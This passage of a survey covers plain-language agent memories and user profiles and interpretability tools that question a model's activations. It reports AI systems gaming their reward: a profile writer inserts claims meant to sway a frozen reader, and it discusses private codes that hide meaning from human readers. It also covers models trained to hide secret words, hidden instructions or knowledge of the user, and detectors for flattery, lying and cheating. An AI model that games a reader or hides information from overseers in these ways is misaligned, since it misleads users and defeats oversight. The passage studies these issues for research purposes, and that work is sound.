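where F is the rule that turns the answers into a prediction. The last expression depends only on z, so the summary is sufficient. In the toy room, asking about the door after both histories requires a "yes" and a "no". One summary can't produce both, so the encoder has to separate the histories.

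The common set must itself be sufficient, and pooling every history's questions doesn't guarantee that, because two histories might have the same answers to all the pooled questions and differ only in which question belonged to which history.

Even the repaired theorem applies only to summaries that give exactly the right answer distribution for every sufficient question. A trained summary gives approximately right answers to a sample of questions, and the theorem doesn't limit how much reward could be lost as a result. So we need experiments to find out whether the summary is good enough.

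### Profiles of film viewers and shoppers

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, film ratings from MovieLens and reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery from Amazon. The encoder read ten items that a user had rated and wrote a profile. The answerer then ranked five pairs of items that the user had not yet rated, and for Amazon it also wrote a review. They used three Google language models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each run, the same weights served as encoder, answerer and decision agent, with a different prompt for each role.

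The table shows how often the answerer ranked a pair correctly, and the average reward for recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after 1,000 rounds of training. The 95% margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Gemma 4B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MovieLens, Gemma 12B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
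| MovieLens, Gemini Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Amazon, Gemma 4B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Amazon, Gemma 12B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Amazon, Gemini Flash | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The biggest improvements are the hardest to interpret. Guessing between two items gives the right answer half the time, so a poor profile alone doesn't explain a score of 0.37. The answers had to follow a strict format, and training penalised any answer that a program couldn't read. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, a model that always guessed and broke the format 26% of the time would score 0.37. Part of the rise to 0.74 may come from learning the answer format.

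The larger Gemma model's rise from 0.58 to 0.84 is better evidence, because that model was already above chance. On Amazon, the larger models gained much less, and for Gemini Flash the margins of error before and after training overlap.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the objective. If 80% of similar users prefer film A, an answerer that always picks A is right 80% of the time. One that picks A 80% of the time, matching the true distribution as the definition requires, is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

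The researchers also varied the number of ranking questions per history on MovieLens. Recommendations generally improved with more questions, and the researchers conclude that a diverse set of questions helps the encoder. But the questions were all of the same kind, and each extra one also gave the models more feedback per history, so the improvement may have come from the amount of feedback rather than the variety of questions. The experiment also doesn't show how questions on other topics, such as why a user liked a film, would affect the results.

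Other design choices mattered at least as much. Replacing the total variation distance with either of two other common divergences lowered the small Gemma model's accuracy on Amazon after training from 0.71 to 0.42 or 0.40. Lengthening profiles beyond about 256 tokens did not help, and on Amazon only short profiles trained reliably.

### Can an outside reader use the profile?

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better profiles, because the answerer trains along with the encoder and might just learn which films most people like. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that predictive performance in many systems built on language models doesn't reflect the quality of the representation.

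An encoder and answerer that share weights can also develop a private code. Suppose the encoder in the toy room writes "The room is cosy" whenever the lamp is on and "The room is pleasant" whenever it is off. After enough training, the answerer could get every question about the lamp right, but a person reading those summaries would learn nothing about the lamp and might form a false impression of the furniture. Training rewards correct answers whether the sentences carry their ordinary meaning or a private one. Tennenholtz and colleagues penalise the encoder for drifting too far from the original language model, which should make strange wording less likely, but a private code can consist of normal sentences.

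One check is to give the profile to a reader who took no part in the training. Tennenholtz and colleagues gave profiles to 24 paid raters and asked them to rank the same kind of item pairs that the answerer ranks. A rater can rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words, so if a profile helps the rater predict the rankings, that meaning carries some of the information.

The published win rate compares raters' accuracy when using trained profiles and untrained ones. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference. On MovieLens, the win rate for trained profiles was 0.55 for the small Gemma model, 0.66 for the larger one and 0.62 for Gemini Flash. On Amazon, the figures were 0.53, 0.61 and 0.59. All six have a margin of error of 0.04.

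For the small Gemma model's profiles on Amazon, the system's own accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.71 with training, but human readers did only slightly better with the trained profiles, and that difference was within the margin of error. We would expect this if most of the system's gain came from learning the answer format or from the answerer's own knowledge. The larger models' profiles did become more useful to people.

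This check is limited because predicting a stranger's taste from a paragraph is hard, as the researchers point out, so people may miss information that is plainly there. A win rate also doesn't measure how accurate the raters were, so two sets of profiles could differ clearly in win rate even if raters were close to guessing with both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the human raters, the trained profiles won more often, with win rates from 0.56 to 0.77. Gemini may be a better reader than the humans, but it comes from the same company as the models that wrote the profiles and might respond to their habits of wording.

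Readers can also compare a profile with the history behind it. One published MovieLens profile describes a user who had rated three *Star Wars* films, *The Matrix*, *The Godfather* and five others. It mentions a "noticeable fondness for European cinema", but *Léon* is the only film in the list that could support this. A person would call this a mistake, but the phrase could still improve the answerer's answers if the answerer had learned to associate it with something else about the user.

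### When the reader is frozen

Freezing the reader during training prevents it and the writer from developing a code together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for LinkedIn members. A small language model writes a short profile from a member's career details and job searches. A larger, frozen model reads the profile and a job posting and predicts whether the member will apply. The writer's reward depends on that prediction and on rules about length and format. The training doesn't use a set of questions about skills, experience or goals, so the writer can include whatever helps the prediction.

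The researchers tried several rewards. One gave 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another also depended on the reader's confidence:

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no) if the member applied, and the reverse if not

With the second reward, the writer began adding claims meant to sway the reader's prediction. One profile describes a consistent interest in system administration and cloud engineering, then calls the member highly relevant to any job in those categories and includes the sentence "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high." The text is readable, but much of it doesn't describe the member. An AI judge rated these profiles at 84.7% for factual accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for profiles from the writer trained on the simple reward.

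Although the frozen model stayed fixed, the writer adapted to it during training, so a useful check needs a reader that training did not target. Arora and colleagues asked 20 LinkedIn employees to rate the profiles written about them, and the average score for factual accuracy was 4.05 out of 5. People can recognise errors about themselves that no other reader would notice, but 20 volunteers from the company are a small and sympathetic sample.

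Without a question set, it is also harder to tell which parts of a profile the writer took from the data. Given only a teacher's current job and education, the writer added public speaking and proficiency in Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues consider this a helpful way to fill in sparse records, but someone reading the profile to find out what information the system holds about a member can't distinguish a plausible guess from a recorded fact.

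In Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, the frozen reader is an embedding model that turns the profile into a latent vector. The reward is higher when that vector is close to the vector of the item the user chose next and far from those of other items. This reward doesn't require the profile to be informative as text, so Tan and colleagues add a multiple-choice question about the next item. The model that wrote the profile also answers this question, which makes a private code possible again.

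### Grading an agent's notes

A user profile is written once from a finished list, but an agent solving a long task has to update its summary after every step, so an early mistake can spread to every later summary. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that keep this summary in plain language. At each step, a language model rewrites the summary using the latest observation, then chooses an action from the new summary without access to the earlier history.

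Strong language models did worse this way than with the full history. In some games, success rates fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The notes were readable, so the researchers could find out why. In one game, a model wrongly assumed that a secret code couldn't contain repeated digits. Elsewhere, models left out facts or recorded events that never happened.

Lidayan and colleagues grade the notes during training to improve them. In one test game, the agent must work out a three-character code. After any series of guesses, a program can calculate which characters are still possible in each position. Another language model extracts the same information from the agent's notes, and the notes score 1 if it matches for every position and 0 otherwise. With ten possible digits in each of three positions, this amounts to 30 fixed yes/no questions, such as "Could the first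 digit still be 7?" Because the model that extracts the answers is separate from the agent, the notes have to be usable by a model other than the one that wrote them.

A 7-billion-parameter model with graded notes made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average. It made 10.8 without grading, and a model trained with the full history made 9.7. The model with graded notes needed at most about 800 tokens at a time, compared with 2,050 for the full-history model.

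In most tasks no program can calculate what the notes ought to contain. For these, Lidayan and colleagues grade the notes by how well the agent's own model can reconstruct the latest observation from them:

grade = log P(o | b, a, b′)

Here o is the observation, b the old notes, a the action and b′ the new notes. By Bayes' rule, the part of this grade that depends on the new notes is

log P(b′ | b, a, o) − log P(b′ | b, a)

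A note therefore gets a high grade if the model would be likely to write it after seeing the observation and unlikely to write it without the observation. In effect, the only question is "What did you just observe?"

This method was tested on a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user and then writes a function. The final code passed 47.9% of its tests with graded notes, 45.5% with ungraded notes and 51.9% with the full history. Copying the observation word for word would earn a good grade even if the details don't matter for the task, and the graded notes were longer than the ungraded ones. The same model writes and decodes the notes, so this method can't rule out a private code, unlike the grading in the code game.

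### Recording doubt

An agent that keeps plain notes often records a guess as a fact. If it thinks a key is probably in the kitchen, it may write "The key is in the kitchen" and later have no reason to look elsewhere. A belief state would keep the probability. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) approximates a belief state in words by writing the agent's belief as a list of short claims and labeling each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

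The designer specifies slots that every belief must fill, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, so the slots work like a fixed question set. One model updates the claims and another chooses actions from them, the goal and the current observation. They start from the same language model and train together, each with its own reward. The reward for the model that writes the beliefs is

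format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

Format is zero if the belief has the wrong structure, which cancels the whole reward. Tracking measures whether the update follows logically from the latest observation, and Correctness measures whether the claims and their labels match the true state of the game. A separate language model judges both. Diversity rewards the use of many different labels, to stop the model from marking everything as certain. Success depends on whether the agent completes the task.

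The diversity reward could encourage a model to express some doubt even when it is rightly certain of everything. The correctness reward works against this, because the claims have to agree with the game. This check requires the true state, which a simulator can provide but which is usually unavailable in a real office or kitchen.

Singh and colleagues trained two small models on one type of text adventure and tested them on three. The models completed 72.8% and 79.3% of tasks on average, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for models trained to choose actions directly. On cooking tasks, however, the larger model completed 69.0%, while its counterpart trained to choose actions directly completed 75.5%.

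The labels also became more accurate during a game. Their Brier score, which measures the squared difference between stated probabilities and the truth, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 (lower is better). In the most common version of this score, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so if the researchers used that version, the labels were still less accurate than that. Like any set of separate answers, the labels also can't express how facts depend on one another.

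Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train an agent to keep notes that reduce its doubt. After every update of the notes, they ask the agent how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing. Training rewards notes that lead to a low-entropy answer, meaning one in which the model is confident about each word, without checking whether the answer is correct.

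In their tests, larger drops in entropy came with higher accuracy, and agents trained this way usually did slightly better than those trained on final results alone. But notes that wrongly say "The lamp is on" may produce a more confident answer than notes that correctly say the lamp's state is unknown. The reward for completing the task discourages such errors only if they affect the result. A confident answer is therefore less informative for inspection than one that was checked against the truth during training.

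### Finding the questions by searching for a small state

So far, a designer has had to decide what to ask or what to reward in the summary. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, start from a finished agent and search for the smallest state that lets it keep working. The agent is GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, and it never changes. What changes is a short computer program that updates the state after each step:

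new state = program(old state, latest observation, last action)

The state counts as sufficient if the agent's success rate drops by at most 10% when it uses the state instead of the full history. This is much less demanding than requiring a summary that could predict the reward of any policy. The agent may act differently as long as it still completes the task. Among the programs that pass, the search favors those that produce shorter states. It may miss a smaller sufficient state, so it can't prove that the one it finds is minimal.

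Another copy of the same language model proposes changes to the program, and the researchers test each version by running the agent with it. When a version fails, the language model compares that version's runs with those of the full-history agent to look for missing information, then revises the program.

In three repeated evaluations on ten kinds of household and science tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the compact states and 80.2% with the full history, a difference within the margin of error. The compact states reduced the amount of text it read by up to 71% in the household tasks and 57% in the science tasks. For two kinds of task, however, the best program the search found just kept the last 40 steps.

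Most of the successful programs have named fields. For a task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, these include the agent's location, the object it is holding and the places it has already searched. Each field answers a question such as "Where have I looked?", so the search for programs produces something like a set of questions.

Because the fields are separate, Chittepu and colleagues could hide some of them from the agent while the program kept updating them. In the cleaning tasks, hiding the fields that record which objects are clean reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object and picked it up but kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. It had never mentioned these fields in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed how much it relied on them. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, because the agent's instructions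 already contained it.

These states are sufficient only for the agent used in the search. When the researchers gave the household programs unchanged to another language model, Qwen-3.5-397B, its overall success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full history, which is within the margin of error. Its success rate on the task of examining an object under a lamp fell from 95% to 84%, but with only 19 test cases, the drop could be due to chance. Chittepu and colleagues recommend repeating the search for each new agent, since a weaker model may need written facts that a stronger one can infer.

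## What can questions reveal about a network that was never trained to answer them?

Researchers can also question a finished network, whose representations are already fixed. Das and colleagues gave an early demonstration with simulated agents that explored a room without any training on the questions that followed.

The room is L-shaped and holds a random selection from 50 kinds of object, such as chairs, teddies and rockets, in ten colours. The agent sees only small first-person pictures and has 30 seconds to explore. It earns a point the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited them all, it can collect the points again. Its memory is a latent vector that it updates after every picture.

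The answerer processes this vector in 12 steps and receives the question at each one. When its one-word answer is wrong, training computes gradients, the corrections to each weight that would make the right word more likely. Gradients normally flow back through every network that contributed to an answer, but Das and colleagues block them between the answerer and the agent, so wrong answers change only the answerer's weights.

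The experiment compares three agents. The plain recurrent agent learns only from the points. CPC|A also learns to tell what it will see after a series of actions apart from scenes in other episodes. SimCore has to generate the future pictures. For comparison, a blind baseline gets the questions but only blank pictures. In an unblocked agent, gradients from the question answering reach the agent's own network, so it learns to remember what the questions require.

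The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine kinds of question.

| System | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Does an object exist? | How many of one colour? | Colour of a nearby object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 4 | 10 | 63 | 24 | 9 |
| Plain recurrent agent | 4 | 10 | 54 | 38 | 9 |
| CPC\|A | 6 | 8 | 64 | 39 | 10 |
| SimCore | 72 | 81 | 72 | 57 | 59 |
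| Unblocked agent | 96 | 81 | 60 | 57 | 72 |

The unblocked agent answers questions such as "What shape is the red object?" correctly 96% of the time, so exploring gives an agent enough information to answer them. The plain agent also visits the objects, but the answerer does no better with that agent's final memory than with blank pictures. With SimCore's memory, the answerer gets the shape right 72% of the time. SimCore has to remember what is in the places it will return to so that it can generate pictures of them, and this seems to be enough for an answerer to name the objects.

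### What a blind guesser gets right

SimCore scores 72% on both shape and existence questions, while the blind baseline scores 4% on shape and 63% on existence. The baseline does better on existence because questions like "Is there a cushion?" have only two possible answers, and one is more common. SimCore gains 68 points over blind guessing on shape but only 9 on existence, where the published margins of error are 3 and 4 points. On one kind of comparison question, SimCore's 73% is one of its highest scores but only 3 points above the baseline.

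The unblocked agent scores only 60% on existence questions, below the blind score. Das and colleagues suggest that learning to explore and to answer every kind of question at once forces compromises. The agent's scores are therefore a rough guide to what is possible and not a strict upper limit.

A low score might also mean that the answerer is too simple. Das and colleagues tested this by varying the answerer's depth, the number of steps it takes before answering. Going from 1 step to 12 improved the answers from SimCore's memory, but further steps made them worse. No depth produced better-than-chance answers from the plain agent's memory. This makes it unlikely that a slightly stronger answerer would have closed the gap between the two agents.

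Poor answers don't prove that an agent has stored nothing. When the researchers trained another network to draw a map of the room from each agent's memory, it drew better maps from CPC|A's memory than from the plain agent's. CPC|A had stored information about the room that barely showed in the answers about objects.

The answerer might also have memorised particular rooms. To check this, Das and colleagues withheld certain combinations of colour and shape from its training. For example, it never saw a case where the blue object was a table, although it saw blue cars and green tables. It did somewhat worse on the withheld combinations than on familiar ones, but still scored well above chance. So it had learned to read colour and shape separately to some extent, which they take as circumstantial evidence that the agent also stores them separately. SimCore also gave the best answers in a second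 simulated environment, without retuning.

### Planting a fact in a language model

Das and colleagues could check every answer because they had built the room and knew what was in it. We have no similar record for checking answers about a language model's activations, and the interesting questions about activations rarely have one-word answers.

Early methods needed no labelled examples or training. They inserted an activation into a copy of the language model and asked that copy to explain it. This is fragile because activations from the middle of a network differ from what its early layers normally receive. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting an activation from a scientific document and asking for the document's topic. The model replied that the document was empty. When asked instead to continue a sentence introducing a scientific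 abstract, it produced text containing some information about the topic.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained the answerer. To get questions with known answers, they planted a fact in the model and then asked about it:

1. They give the model an instruction, such as to be a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, such as "What color is the sky?"
2. The model replies in character: "It be blue, matey."
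3. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate."
4. The researchers record the model's activations while it processes the prompt, and pair them with each question and answer.

This produced 16,732 examples. The instruction sets a goal in 4,670 of them, sets a persona in 3,359, and supplies information to draw on in the other 8,703.

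The answerer is a copy of the model under study. At its first layer, activations from layer 15 replace its own, and the question follows them. Training raises the probability that the copy gives to the correct answer. The copy can also learn to handle activations from a later layer, which it cannot do without this training.

An answerer could succeed at this task by picking out the word "pirate" from the activations over the instruction. To prevent that, Pan and colleagues sometimes provide only the activations over "What color is the sky?" These still contain information about the pirate, because attention lets each position in a transformer draw on earlier ones.

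The labels describe what the instruction asked for, which may differ from what the activations contain. Pan and colleagues found that the model didn't always follow its instructions, so they made the instructions more emphatic and had a stronger model write many of the conversations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) objects that many of the answers are hard to recover from the activations. Training on such examples may teach an answerer to guess.

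### Reading a hidden persona

In the main reading test, a model gets a hidden instruction to act as one of 25 people, and the answerer has to identify that person using only the activations over the user's words. Those words are the same for every persona, so a correct answer has to depend on how the hidden instruction changed the activations.

One list mixed scientists, politicians and fictional characters, and a harder one contained only scientists. For the scientists, the researchers asked the answerer for the person's most famous discovery, and GPT-4 matched the reply to a name. For comparison, GPT-4 read the conversation, including the model's replies but not the hidden instruction. The answerer did better by 2.7 percentage points on the mixed list and by 18.7 on the scientists. In one case the replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only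 the answerer recovered enough detail to identify Shannon.

Accuracy rose sharply with model size. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 30% on the mixed list and 12% on the scientists. With 3 billion, the scores were 96% and 88%, and with 8 billion, 100% and 92%. The answerer is always a copy of the model it reads, so the two grew together, and the improvement could come from richer activations or from a better answerer.

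A second test compared the answerer with linear probes from an earlier study. One task was to name a country's currency from the activations for a phrase that mentions the country, such as Italy. Averaged over the first 15 layers, the answerer was right 87% of the time and the probes 18%. The answerer was also better at naming an athlete's sport (90% against 54%), but worse at naming an athlete's position (65% against 76%). It can also draw on its own knowledge for these questions, since an answerer that recognises only "Italy" in the activations can supply "euro" itself.

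*Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. Other groups have instead trained their own versions on Pan and colleagues' data, the best known being activation oracles.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues expanded the training far beyond hidden instructions to test whether an oracle could answer questions unlike those in its training. They trained oracles for three open models, with 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters, and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. As in LatentQA, each oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads. This should help with the problem of arbitrary coordinates, because the copy initially encodes information in the same way as the original.

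The oracle's prompt consists of the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder by adding the recorded activation v:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. If h = (6, 8), with length 10, and v = (30, −40), with length 50, then v shrinks to (6, −8), and adding it to h gives h′ = (12, 0). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the rescaling removes that difference. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as LatentQA does, but the oracle's activations at the placeholders at this layer then grew 100,000-fold during training.

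The training mixture for the open models has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions come from Pan and colleagues' data.
- 336,000 yes/no questions come from seven existing datasets, with questions such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 examples ask for the words just before or just after the place where the activations were recorded.

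The last kind needs no labels, because any text supplies the answer, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and test had their best results with the full mixture. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues also tried keeping the total at 400,000 examples and using 60% of them for predicting nearby words. Most results improved, even though the oracle was trained on fewer actual questions. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip for this model and 90 chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter one.

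### One query from start to finish

One test uses models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but has learned never to say it. The word appears neither in the prompt nor in the text used to train the model, so an oracle can't find it by reconstructing what the model has read. A query goes as follows:

1. The researcher sends the secretive model a demand: "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"
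2. The model processes the demand. Its reply would not reveal the word, but the query doesn't need the reply.
3. The researcher records one activation halfway through the network's layers, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At this point the model has taken in the whole demand and is about to respond.
4. The researcher writes the oracle's prompt, with the layer number, one placeholder and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"
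5. The oracle processes the prompt through its second layer. The researcher's program rescales the recorded activation and adds it at the placeholder.
6. In the remaining layers, the words of the question can draw on the placeholder through attention, just as they would draw on a word. The oracle then writes its answer one token at a time.
7. The researcher compares the answer with the word that the model was trained to hide.

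In an actual investigation, nobody would know the word, so the last step would be missing. The researcher could only rephrase the question, try other positions and layers, or look for evidence in the model's behaviour.

The choice of position can change the result. For the secret word, a single activation from the marker worked better than activations from the whole prompt. Bauer and colleagues found the opposite when they asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. Their judge gave the original oracle's explanations an average score of 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The reasons for the change may be spread over many words, whereas the secret word matters most when the model answers.

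### How the oracles did

None of the oracles had seen activations from a specially trained model, so the secret-word test was far from their training. Using activations from the whole prompt, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter model followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to disclose. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, and the best earlier method did so in 52%. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and reported the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The earlier methods were also tuned for each task, often in several steps.

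Karvonen and colleagues also subtracted a model's original activations from those it produced after further training on bad advice, and gave the oracle only the difference. An AI investigator used the oracle's descriptions to work out what had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, where 2 means the investigator recognised the topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful. It scored about the same with an earlier method that needed tuning for each model.

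A fourth test used models that had learned to tailor their replies to the user's gender but to deny knowing it. On all four tests, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method for reading activations, and on three they also matched or beat methods that only prompt the model and read its output.

The results were weaker for facts about 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies that gave each person a favourite food, sport and so on, and recorded the activations over a sentence containing only the person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the Claude oracle reached 35%. The models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. A model may look up a favourite food only when asked about it, in which case the activations recorded over the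 name would not yet contain the answer.

### Making the answerer show its evidence

An activation oracle answers without indicating which part of the activation led to the answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) add a readable step between the activation and the answer. An encoder first turns each activation into a short list of active concepts. The answerer then receives the list and the question, but not the activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the list can't depend on the answer someone hopes for.

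The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the space of activations. For an activation a, it calculates

a′ = E × TopK(W × a + b)

W and b give every concept a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and E turns the result back into a vector that the answerer can take as input. This leaves only 16 concepts per token, but a 30-token message can still produce 480 entries.

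Huang and colleagues train the encoder and the answerer on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens, and the model under study reads the first two. The encoder lists concepts for the second piece, and the answerer uses the lists to predict the third. This training rewards the encoder for listing concepts that help predict what comes next, whatever the topic. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train only the answerer on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether they are married. On questions about gender and age, which were kept out of this training, the system did about as well as a LatentQA answerer that had access to the whole activation.

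The concepts have no names because nobody chooses them in advance. An automated system collects passages in which a concept is active and writes a description of what they share. Readers can then check an answer against the list of active concepts behind it. When the model refused dangerous requests, it usually said that it was protecting the user. The answerer mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself. In 48 of 50 refusals, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts.

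The description and the answer come from different procedures, so their agreement is some evidence for both. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active in many texts that have nothing to do with liability. A better-supported case concerns a model that wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. About 30% of the answerer's replies mentioned dates and times, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this mistake.

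The short list makes answers easier to audit, but it can also drop information that the question needs. Huang and colleagues disguised dangerous requests in three ways and asked the answerer what the model was thinking about. When the request was part of a dream, the system recognised the danger half the time, while all other methods stayed below 30%. With another disguise, giving the answerer the full activation more than tripled its success, though it had never trained on full activations.

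### Successors in 2026

Bauer and colleagues kept the design of activation oracles but changed the questions. A language model split the written reasoning of the model under study into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On a set of tests where guessing scores 0, this change alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Combined with activations from five neighbouring layers, training text written by the model itself and a stronger injection, it raised the score to 0.435. The answers became more specific and contained fewer invented details, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still often make things up.

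Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 28 steps. They trained answerers on about 2.5 million questions to describe the finished image from activations recorded during those steps. For example, when the prompt is "capital letter a", an answerer might have to say what colour the letter will be, which the prompt doesn't specify.

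Like Das and colleagues, they measured how well an answerer did without the representation. One baseline got no activations, and another got activations from the wrong image. The second is a stricter control because activations from another image look like normal input and just don't match the question. Both did poorly. The answerer with the right activations also beat a larger vision model that was given the unfinished picture, and its lead was greatest at step 6, when the picture is still blurred. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already readable at that stage, while answers about textures, clothing and colours improved later.

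*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training a language model to take on an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model has just done or will do next. Instead of relying on recorded activations, the observer uses the model's own weights and has access to everything the model computed during the conversation, whereas an oracle receives only the activations that someone selected.

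Five tests measured how well each method detected behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random case of the behaviour than to a random case without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907. An outside model that read the transcript averaged 0.828, which was better than an activation oracle (0.796) or asking the model directly (0.776).

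Two larger models with the same training data but different weights reached only 0.684 and 0.647 as observers. This suggests that the observer benefits from privileged information, meaning facts about a model's internal state that cannot be inferred from its input alone. However, the observer's answers concern the whole conversation, so a researcher can't use them to learn what a particular activation encodes.

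### One answerer or many probes?

An answerer saves researchers from training a new probe for every question. It also works when they don't know the possible answers. Pan and colleagues could not use a linear probe to find hidden personas, because a probe can only give answers from a list fixed in training and the personas were new. Because the question is an input, a researcher can also follow a surprising answer with a more specific question straight away.

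For a known property with enough labelled examples, a probe is usually a better tool than an activation oracle. A linear yes/no probe on a latent vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights and takes one line of arithmetic, while an oracle runs a model with billions of weights for each query. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks of this sort consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

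Free-form answers also depend on the wording of the question. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings for each method and kept the best. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more careful way to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. The researchers asked the question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results and repeated this at three depths in the network. Averaging over both orders cancels any preference for the option that comes last, but not other effects of the wording.

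An oracle can also consistently favor one answer. On a flattery-detection test, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle mostly said "No" and was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when flattery was present, with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe's user would see such a score and could adjust the threshold, while someone reading only the oracle's answers would conclude that it had found nothing. Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026).

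Because users can ask an oracle anything, they can also easily ask questions it can't answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports useful results on tasks close to the oracle's training, such as predicting nearby words or choosing among plausible reasons for a change of mind. But when a model was working on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle could not identify what was confusing the model. An oracle replies to such questions as fluently as to those it can answer, whereas a probe trained for one property can't be asked them at all.

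## Does the answer come from the representation or from the answerer?

An answerer replies to every question, so some of its answers will be right even if the representation contributed nothing. Suppose the door in the toy room is now open 90% of the time, and an answerer gets "Is the door open?" right 92% of the time. An answerer that ignored the representation and always said "yes" would be right 90% of the time, so the 92% is little evidence that the answers come from the representation.

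The figure also doesn't show which doors the answerer gets right. Among 1,000 rooms, 900 doors are open and 100 are closed. An answerer that rarely answers "no" might be right about all 900 open doors but only 20 of the closed ones. A balanced answerer might be right about 92% of each, or 828 open doors and 92 closed ones. Both score 92% overall, but averaging the success rates for open and closed doors gives the balanced answerer 92% and the other 60%.

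Small tests add to the problem, because about one in three samples of 100 rooms will contain 92 or more open doors by chance.

Real answerers are also biased toward certain guesses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how further training changed a model. In one test, each model had its own target word. For one family of models, the descriptions mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where the target was a different word, which explains why the system seemed to do well on "book".

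*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an online write-up of tests on publicly released oracles, reports something similar with arithmetic. The researchers asked an oracle to predict a model's result before the model wrote it. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", whether the true result was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's other candidate answers.

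### Recovered text and extra computation

An answer can depend on the activation and still reveal little about the network. Suppose the toy network receives the sentence "Ana walked in from the corridor, still carrying her box" instead of a picture. If the representation preserves the words, an answerer can recover them and infer that the door is open, even if the network never did. Researchers call this text inversion. The user learns only what they could have learned by reading the sentence.

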